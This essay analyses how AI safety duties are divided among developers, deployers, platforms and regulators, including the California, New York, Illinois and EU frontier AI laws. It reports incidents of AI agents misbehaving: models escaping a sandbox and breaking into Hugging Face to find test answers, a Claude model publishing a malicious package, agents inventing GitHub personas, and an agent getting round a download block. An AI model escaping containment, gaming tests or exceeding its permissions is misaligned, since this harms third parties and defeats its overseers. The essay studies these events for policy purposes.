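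| Name who may demand performance | The report must go to the Office of Emergency Services. |
| Provide a backup | If the developer says nothing, somebody else can report. |

A shared duty loses something at each step toward becoming a specific one, and an incident in July 2026 shows how much. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

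When the shared aim of prevention is divided into tasks, the duty to report incidents covers only a small part of that aim. A report about one company's model can warn the others, but it comes after something has gone wrong. A developer could report every incident on time and still cause a disaster. Other duties can cover testing and security, but no duty will cover a danger that nobody thought of when the tasks were drawn up.

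The law gives the duty to the developer, which knows the most about the model but may not be the first to notice the harm. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own test. Because the 15 days run from discovery, a developer that monitors its models badly has less to report. Schulz warns in *So What's My Part?* that it is easy to go wrong when moving from what we ought to do together to what each of us ought to do. It would be such a mistake to conclude that, since developers must report, nobody else needs to keep watch.

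Fixing a standard makes breaches easy to identify, but it also leaves some frightening events outside the duty. KQED reports that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody had died or been injured, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes this kind of safety test. A lawyer might contest the last point, because the exception is for tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway, and a spokesperson said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Another company could have kept quiet without obviously breaking the law.

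Naming the Office of Emergency Services as the recipient of incident reports gives that office a clear claim to them, but it doesn't give the public the same claim. Officials also can't easily pursue a missing report if they don't know an incident happened. KQED observes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

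As a backup, SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the public channel uses the same definition of an incident, so it doesn't cover events that the definition leaves out. A stronger backup would make others responsible when the party assigned a duty fails to carry it out. Schroeder imagines three musicians who owe their host a painted house in return for rehearsal space. If one falls ill, the other two can't satisfy the host by saying that they have each painted their third. They owe him a whole house, and the three can settle among themselves who let whom down. But such a backup brings back some of the vagueness that assigning the duty was supposed to remove. If four other companies must step in when one fails, they need to know when it has failed and which of them must act first.

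### Rules and duties of care

A speed limit is a rule, while "drive carefully" is a standard. Under the rule, drivers know in advance what counts as a breach, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to prove it. But if the limit is 30 miles an hour, a careful driver doing 31 on an empty road breaks it, while someone doing 29 past a school in thick fog complies with it. The standard handles both cases better, but it leaves the meaning of "carefully" to be argued in court.

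The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply. A rule is therefore worth writing for a situation that will come up often. Companies release models and discover incidents regularly, so rules about testing and reporting are probably worth writing. A new route to catastrophe may come up only once, and nobody can write a rule for it beforehand.

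Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, calls due care perhaps the most important imperfect duty. It accompanies our other duties and requires us to pay attention, prepare, and respond to unexpected circumstances. On this view, an imperfect duty allows discretion because the task needs it, not as a favour to the person who has the duty. A safety team needs discretion for the same reason a surgeon does, and would misuse it by treating it as permission to do less.

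OpenAI's escaped models show the difference between a specific rule and a duty of care. If a rule had required developers to test hacking abilities only in an environment with no direct connection to the internet, OpenAI's sandbox would apparently have complied, and the models would still have got out. Under a duty of care, a court could ask whether a careful company would have relied on a single software service to contain models whose hacking skills it was testing with the filters off. That seems the better question, though it is much easier to ask after the flaw has come to light.

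The escape doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI was careless. "Failure isn't proof of negligence; success is consistent with it," Herman writes. The second point makes it hard to rely on lawsuits, because someone usually has to suffer harm before a court hears a negligence claim. A careless developer that is lucky enough to cause no harm usually avoids liability, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to hear a claim. Even when the law specifies who owes a duty of care, the duty remains partly imperfect, because nobody knows exactly what it required until a judge decides.

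Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes that AI companies should follow specific regulations and also remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Complying with the regulations would not protect them from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives don't align. The drawback of Amodei's proposal is that a company could do everything the regulator asked and still lose in court. But if compliance were a complete defence, a developer that spotted a danger missing from the rules would have no legal reason to address it. For risks this new, that would be worse than leaving companies with some uncertainty.

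### What voluntary agreements have achieved

AI companies have tried Buchanan's route several times. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments specified who had to act, what they had to do and by when. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody outside the company could compel it to keep to them.

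Companies have since weakened the promises that mattered most. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its grades are not neutral, but anyone can check this finding by comparing a company's old policy with its new one. The finding is evidence against Buchanan's hope that agreements reduce laxity, at least when those who make a promise can also rewrite it. The written pledges still did some good, because without them the institute would have had nothing to compare.

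On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so only two of the pressures that Mill thought could exact a duty remain, public opinion and the signatories' consciences.

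Two proposals at the end of November 2026 went further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) reports in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI wants those limits to evolve and would have developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

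That is a little harsh, because OpenAI has at least suggested what to measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* words or pieces of words, and the model gave the *i*-th one a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, then

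perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum score for every company's model. The companies would have to agree on that minimum, on who may check their figures, and on which text to use, since the same model scores differently on poetry and computer code.

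Anthropic began by acting alone. Amodei calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure then leads its rivals to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters.

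One recent example is encouraging. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. The essay's plan included embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to having them, and within weeks the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the accord also followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, which could have produced the same result.

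In November Amodei announced a more demanding step. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, he wrote in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, so the delay is a real sacrifice. But the world may gain less than six weeks, because Anthropic's rivals remained free to carry on.

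In his essay, Amodei also asks for legislation, including a compulsory wait before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster and faster without enough human oversight. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Buchanan's account of assurance suggests a charitable explanation for the difference, which is that Anthropic would accept the longer wait if it knew that its competitors had to wait too. A cynic would say instead that the company is taking credit for a weaker version of its own proposal.

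## On what grounds should one actor be named and not another?

Whether companies accept safety duties voluntarily or a legislature imposes them, somebody has to decide which organisation gets which task. Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose AI model, 2,000 other businesses (its deployers) have built products on it, and a cloud company rents out the computers that run it. Researchers then discover that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. There are at least six grounds for choosing who should fix this: contribution to the danger, fault, capacity, benefit, special role, and the cost of prevention.

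### Dividing what a group owes

Schulz argues that we can't work out what one actor must do from a shared duty alone. We also need a distributive scheme, which is a premise about how to divide the duty. Shared claims need one too. If ten guests at a birthday party together have a claim to the whole cake, it doesn't follow that Fernando, one of the guests, may have a tenth of it, unless we add that the guests should share equally. We could instead give the hungriest guests more, make sure that everyone gets some, or draw lots.

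A student climate society, for example, has a duty to organise a protest. The protest needs a permit, a social media campaign and a banner. With three members doing one task each, there are six ways to divide the work, and many more if members can split tasks or do nothing. Every division produces a protest, so the society's duty doesn't determine whether Aisha should paint the banner.

Schulz thinks that theorists of collective duties have neglected the question of who should be assigned which duty. On Collins's account, members should set up roles that are sufficient for the goal and then perform them. This leaves open which arrangement they should choose when several would be sufficient. Schwenkenbecher treats the division of burdens as secondary, partly because an unfair share is a weak excuse for refusing when refusal would endanger someone's life. This is a fair point about emergencies,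 but legislators usually write safety laws beforehand, when there is time to argue about fairness, and a company that thinks its share is unfair will probably fight it.

Some groups have already divided the work among their members. Schulz imagines a swimmer struggling 300 metres from shore. A trained lifeboat crew can launch at once because each member has a post, while bystanders who take the same boat must first agree who steers. The AI industry is more like the bystanders. A named company also faces the same problem internally, because it must divide the task among its own staff.

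### Contribution and fault

Miller (2001), in *Distributing Responsibilities*, uses "remedial responsibility" to mean a special obligation to put a bad situation right. On Miller's connection theory, this obligation falls on agents who are connected to the people in trouble in certain ways. An agent may have caused the trouble, be to blame for it, be able to relieve it, or belong to the same community as the victims. Miller later added benefit as another connection. None of these connections automatically outranks the others, so we have to weigh them case by case. Miller later asked the same question about climate change in the lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008).

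Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that a state might escape the duty to relieve suffering that it caused in another country and is to blame for. A developer could likewise escape the duty to repair damage it caused if a rich government were better at repairing it.

Most people would start with whoever created the danger. In *Applying the contribution principle*, Barry (2005) examines the view that we are responsible for addressing or preventing severe deprivation to the extent that we have contributed to it. This seems fair, and it gives companies a reason to create fewer dangers. Barry's main concern is what people should do when they don't know whether they contributed. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Asking someone to help when they did not in fact contribute is much less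 bad, so Barry would err in favour of the victims and ask people to act even if they only suspect that they contributed substantially. By this standard, a developer could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had proved its model was involved.

Causal contribution is a poor ground for naming one actor because so many people contribute. If a model learned its chemistry from textbooks, patents, forum posts and online lectures, a chemist who posted her lectures in 2009 contributed to what it can do, but it would be absurd to make her test it. Montero (2008), in *Global deprivation*, rejects the contribution principle partly because it assumes that merely causing a problem can be enough to give someone a special responsibility for its costs.

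Assigning duties only to actors at fault excludes the chemist, who did nothing wrong, and includes a developer that skipped its tests to save money. It also protects careful companies from paying for careless ones. But a new model needs testing even if its developer has done nothing wrong, and the person most at fault may be the one we would trust least with the task. For example, a plan to recover a stolen model should not rely on the thief who offered it to terrorists.

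Iris Marion Young wanted responsibility to depend less on fault but still on contribution. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) argues that obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, even when they live under different governments. Young's best-known example is the clothing trade. Someone who buys a cheap shirt has broken no rule, and blaming one sweatshop owner doesn't explain why so many others run similar factories. On Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can fulfil only by acting together. In deciding what to do, they should consider their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their collective ability.

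Young's social connection model suits the race between AI companies, in which investors and business customers reward whoever releases first. It is less useful for choosing one actor to carry out a duty, such as closing the nerve agent gap, because Young meant to spread responsibility widely. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. In AI, for example, a government testing institute may have good reason to help even if it did nothing to start the race, while someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe has added to the demand for AI and owes very little.

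### Capacity, benefit and role

A strong swimmer who sees a child drowning should go in, even if someone else pushed the child. When the danger is urgent, capacity is among the strongest grounds for naming an actor, because giving a duty to someone who can't perform it protects nobody. Laws that apply only to the largest developers rely partly on this ground.

Assigning a duty to whoever is most able to carry it out can reward incompetence. Suppose one developer has spent years building an excellent safety team, while its rival has hired nobody. If ability is the only criterion, the careful company must test both companies' models, and the rival has a reason never to learn how. Ability can also change. Legislators who find that a regulator can't test a model may be able to give it the money and staff, so today's abilities shouldn't settle who holds a duty meant to last for decades.

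It also seems fair to ask those who profit from a risky activity to pay for making it safe, but those who benefit most don't always create the most danger or control the activity. A laboratory that gives its model away may earn nothing from it and still create more danger than a company that sells access, because nobody can recall the copies. A patient whose cancer an AI system spots early may gain more than any shareholder does, but she has no control over the system and no duty to test its safety.

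Lifeguards must rescue swimmers even when a stronger swimmer is sunbathing nearby. Everybody on the beach relies on them, so the sunbather doesn't need to keep watch. The great advantage of a special role like this is that it makes clear who must act. But it does so only after someone has created the role. A legislature that is still deciding what a safety regulator should do can't justify assigning it the tests by saying that testing is its role.

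### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. That often means putting the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it for the least money, even if that party did nothing wrong.

Suppose the developer could remove the nerve agent risk by retraining its model for $5 million, or each of the 2,000 deployers could install a filter for $10,000. The filters would cost $20 million in total, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, and giving it the task saves $15 million. At these prices, the developer is cheaper whenever there are more than 500 deployers.

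Reliability is another reason to name the developer. A terrorist needs only one unfiltered product, and if each of the 2,000 deployers independently has a 99 per cent chance of installing its filter properly, we should expect about 20 to fail. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

Different facts would change the answer. If only 50 of the deployers sold products that exposed the model's knowledge of chemistry, their filters would cost $500,000, a tenth of the price of retraining. Or retraining might make the model useless to chemists who design medicines. If that lost $30 million of value, the developer's total cost would be $35 million, and the 2,000 filters would be cheaper.

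Often nobody knows in advance who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that the law should then put the cost of the harm on whoever can most easily pay that party to act. A developer that has contracts with all 2,000 deployers is well placed to do that.

Many people dislike the cheapest cost avoider principle because the cheapest cost avoider may be the victim. The Federalist Society's explanation gives the example of a factory that pollutes a nearby household. If moving the household is the cheapest solution, the household may have to move, even though it was not bothering anyone. The principle can also favour holding the factory liable without fault, since it has the most information about its operations and the most control over them.

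Putting the whole cost on one party can also make the others careless. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi note in *Sharing Residual Liability* (2016) that tort law has traditionally put residual liability, which covers the losses that remain when everyone has taken due care, entirely on either the injurer or the victim. They find that dividing it between the two may sometimes be better. An AI deployer that expects the developer to pay for everything has little reason to investigate a suspicious customer.

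### When the grounds disagree

The original case is easy because nearly every ground supports naming the developer. The developer trained the model, can retrain it, earns money from it, and can remove the risk most cheaply.

Now suppose the developer has published the model for anyone to download and then laid off most of its staff. It can't alter the downloaded copies. Almost everyone who uses the model runs it on the cloud company's machines. The cloud company had no part in training the model, but it could detect and block the dangerous requests at a cost of $3 million.

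| Ground | If the developer still controls the model | If the developer has released the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Developer | Developer |
| Fault | Nobody yet | Developer, if the release was careless |
| Capacity | Developer | Cloud company |
| Benefit | Developer, then deployers | Cloud company and deployers |
| Special role | Whoever already has the job | Whoever already has the job |
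| Lowest cost | Developer ($5 million) | Cloud company ($3 million) |

Assigning the task by contribution gives it to a company that can't do it, while assigning it by capacity leaves a company that did nothing wrong with a $3 million bill. Deciding separately who should act and who should pay avoids both problems. The cloud company should block the requests because it can, and the developer should reimburse it because the developer created the danger. This also partly answers Brooks's objection, since the company that caused the danger still has to pay even though another company is better able to end it.

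If the developer has no money left, a fund that every developer pays into before releasing a model could cover the cost. The United States has paid to clean up some abandoned toxic waste sites this way, by taxing the oil and chemical industries. Such a fund is a little unfair to careful developers, but it is fairer than charging the cloud company alone and much safer than doing nothing.

### What 272 experts thought

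Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who was responsible for addressing AI's dangers (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, June 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

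The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI-assisted weapons, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- *obligation*, or how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk;
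- *capability*, or how far it has the necessary skills and resources;
- *causal influence*, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and gave governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) a 4 or 5 for most of them. "Affected stakeholders", people affected by AI even if they never use it, mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert thought holding them responsible would add to the harm because they lack the power to reduce the risks. Young might have disagreed because victims have an especially strong interest in change, but that interest gives them a reason to campaign for safety without making them responsible for providing it.

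The experts know a lot about who has which skills, and their broad agreement is useful evidence of that. A legislature that wanted to leave AI safety mainly to users would have to explain what these experts had missed. It is less clear what a rating of 5 means, because Saeri and colleagues asked for a single number and acknowledge that they didn't separate who could act from who should. A developer that has released a model it can't recall would score high on causal influence but low on capability, so two experts who agreed on all the facts could still rate it differently.

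A rating of 5 also doesn't specify how much an actor should do. Developers and governments can both be "primarily responsible" for the same risk, which leaves open how to divide the work between them. Saeri and colleagues worry that both could fail together, because competition tempts developers to skip precautions and to press governments for weaker rules.

Saeri and colleagues call the remaining disagreements "largely normative", meaning that they are about values more than facts, so more surveys wouldn't settle them. One dissenter, commenting on discrimination by AI, compared AI to a knife and argued that if we hold makers more responsible than users for knife crime, makers will end up selling only blunt knives. Another expert replied, in effect, that the companies providing the infrastructure are often highly responsible too, because they decide which models and safety checks are available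 and at what price.

The knife argument, that responsibility lies with the user rather than the maker, suits everyday harms better than catastrophes. Police can arrest someone who stabs a neighbour, and the threat of prison deters others. Punishing the user after a nerve agent attack would not save the victims, so it makes more sense to make the tool less dangerous beforehand.

The choice of experts may also matter. About 79 per cent were from Europe or North America, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. A panel of developers might have given developers lower scores.

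### Who could have stopped it?

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, November 2026) approaches the choice of actor by analysing 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules or exceeded their instructions, most of them while developers or their partners were training or testing models. Lemieux and Abouzeid borrow three roles from criminology. A handler controls the potential offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager runs the setting where the two meet.

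The actors in all three roles failed in July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was the handler, and it had no monitor reading its models' reasoning. It was also the place manager, running the software service through which the models reached the internet. Hugging Face was the guardian, and its security system detected signs of the attack but did not alert the staff on duty.

Lemieux and Abouzeid use these roles to allocate responsibility for prevention:

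| Actor | What it controls | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, monitoring and its own test environment | Primary for most kinds of misconduct, including break-ins and hidden mistakes |
| Evaluation partner or deployer | The environment where others test or use the model | Shared for break-ins by single agents; primary when agents drift into coordination such as price-fixing |
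| Operator of a particular agent | Its instructions and permissions | Primary when the agent coerces people |
| Platforms, including victims' own systems | Accounts, access and alarms | Shared for break-ins and coercion |
| The AI system | None of the conditions that produce its conduct | None |

This allocation concerns prevention, and Lemieux and Abouzeid keep it separate from blame and legal liability. They warn that someone's ability to control a risk is a reason to consider giving them a duty, but "not proof that a legal duty exists".

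The warning matters because in three cases, platforms and victims could have fixed the problem most easily. During testing by Anthropic, a Claude model registered with PyPI, a public library of software packages, using a disposable email address that PyPI hadn't blocked. It then published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. In a British government test, agents invented people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. In the third case, an agent that was blocked from downloading a public dataset from an Australian health agency fetched it from the agency's less protected test server.

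Better checks by PyPI, GitHub and the agency might have stopped all three. But if the cheapest cost avoider always had the duty, a nonprofit software library would have to protect others from experiments by some of the world's richest companies. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that a victim's duty, if there is one, should depend on proportionality, the victim's resources and an independent legal or contractual obligation. Separating the duty to act from the duty to pay also helps here, because PyPI could run the extra checks and developers could pay for them.

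Developers are prominent in the table partly because of which incidents were available. Lemieux and Abouzeid could study only failures that somebody had noticed and disclosed. A developer controls much more during training and testing than it does once thousands of businesses are using its model. Deployers and operators might have a larger share in a similar study of products in everyday use.

### Everyone else in the chain

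Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects to safety rules that focus on the developer's model. The model's behaviour depends on the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set its safety thresholds. It also depends on whoever later deploys it, connects it to tools and gives it instructions. Singhal argues that rules which treat the model as the only source of its failures leave these people out. After an incident, the company adds a safeguard to the model, and nobody asks who decided to use the model in the way that led to the incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for instance, covers some deception by a model without mentioning whoever prompted or configured it.

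A developer could test its model thoroughly and still miss a danger that a deployer introduces later. In one experiment that Singhal cites, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on a narrow collection of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

The objection is a good reason to name more than one duty-bearer, but tracing responsibility to everyone who shaped the model would again include the chemist whose lectures are online. Singhal's answer is to hold people to account "according to their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". This is close to combining capacity with special role, and it would excuse almost everyone whose writing ended up in the training data, but not developers. Singhal would require a developer that keeps its methods secret to prove that its model did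 not cause a reported harm.

In the nerve agent case, this means the developer should still retrain the model, but the deployers are not free to ignore the danger. A deployer that fine-tunes the model afterwards should have to retest it, because that deployer may be the only company that knows what changed.

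## Which developers does the law name, and what must they do?

A legislature that wants AI developers to do most of the work of keeping their powerful models safe has to specify which companies it means. Legislators do this by describing the companies instead of naming them, and they leave each company to work out whether it fits the description. A statute that listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would miss a start-up founded next year, and would still apply to a listed company that had stopped working on AI.

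Four laws assign safety duties to developers of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, which goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act also places duties on makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

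The three state laws share most of their wording, so a company that understands California's law knows most of what the other two require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as a common model for state regulation.

### Describing a company without naming it

All four laws start from the computing power used in training, which they measure in operations. An operation is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

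A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it over the EU's line but not California's. If its developer then adds 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws count this later training too, so the model is now over their line as well.

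The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It is useful because developers can tell before training whether they will cross the threshold, since they have to reserve their computers in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission expects companies, before the main training run, to estimate the total computing power they will use, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold.

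The state laws then use revenue to decide which developers have the full set of duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. An independent start-up might raise $3 billion, spend most of it on training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and sell nothing. In California it would have to publish a short report when it released the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident, but it would not have to write a safety plan. It also would not face SB 53's fines if it failed to report an incident, because those fines apply only to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois limit their main fines in the same way.

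New York's RAISE Act as first passed covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. High spending shows that a company is serious, but the cost of a given training run falls as chips improve. If prices halved, a run that costs $160 million today would cost $80 million, and the law would no longer cover an equally dangerous model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended version instead uses California's revenue test to identify large developers.

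The European Commission explains that it can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its developer used less computing power than the threshold, based on criteria such as how many users the model has and which tools it can operate. Designation can cover a model that no formula would identify, provided that somebody notices it. However, a company may not know beforehand that it will have these duties. It can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months.

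A company over the EU's threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime. It can't avoid them by citing its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. This seems right, because otherwise a company could use the safety work it has already done to avoid having to continue it.

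Several organisations may also build one model together. The EU calls the company responsible for a model its provider, and the guidelines explain how to identify it. If one company hires another to build a model and releases it under its own name, the hiring company is the provider. A website that only hosts someone else's model is not its provider. When a consortium releases a model, the provider is usually its coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. Rival companies that build a model jointly would benefit from agreeing who the provider is before anything goes wrong.

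### What counts as a catastrophe

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
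- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exclusion is sensible if a model recites a page from a chemistry textbook. The case is harder if a model combines facts from forty scientific papers into one clear set of instructions, because the instructions may not have been public even though every fact was.

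The words "single incident" could also be hard to apply. Suppose a criminal uses a model's advice to poison the water in ten towns over a year, killing 30 people in each. The attacks kill 300 people in total, but none kills more than 50. A court might treat the ten attacks as one incident, but the statutes don't specify whether it should.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers some of the slow, widely spread harms that the state laws leave out. But a company can't easily tell when it has reduced such a risk enough.

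| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or official designation |
| Revenue test for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
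| Harm in view | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | Same as California | Significant harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

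The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. Three per cent of a $50 billion turnover is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. New York's maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster notes, until the amendment cut both by 90 per cent.

### Plans, reports and results

The laws contain three kinds of duty. In a restaurant, for example, a *plan duty* would require the owner to write hygiene rules and follow them. A *reporting duty* would require the owner to tell an inspector when customers fall ill. A *result duty* would require the owner to keep the fridge below 5°C, whatever the restaurant's own rules say.

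California's main planning requirement for a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the dangers of using its models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

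California's SB 53 does not set the level of danger at which a company must act, and neither do the other two state laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than SB 53 because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects. That makes it harder for a company to publish only vague statements, but the test it describes in detail could still be a weak one.

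The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

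An audit like this can expose a company that promises tests and doesn't run them. It is much less useful against a company that promises very little, because the audits check companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

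Most of the other state duties involve reporting. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are valuable because a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's escaped models showed.

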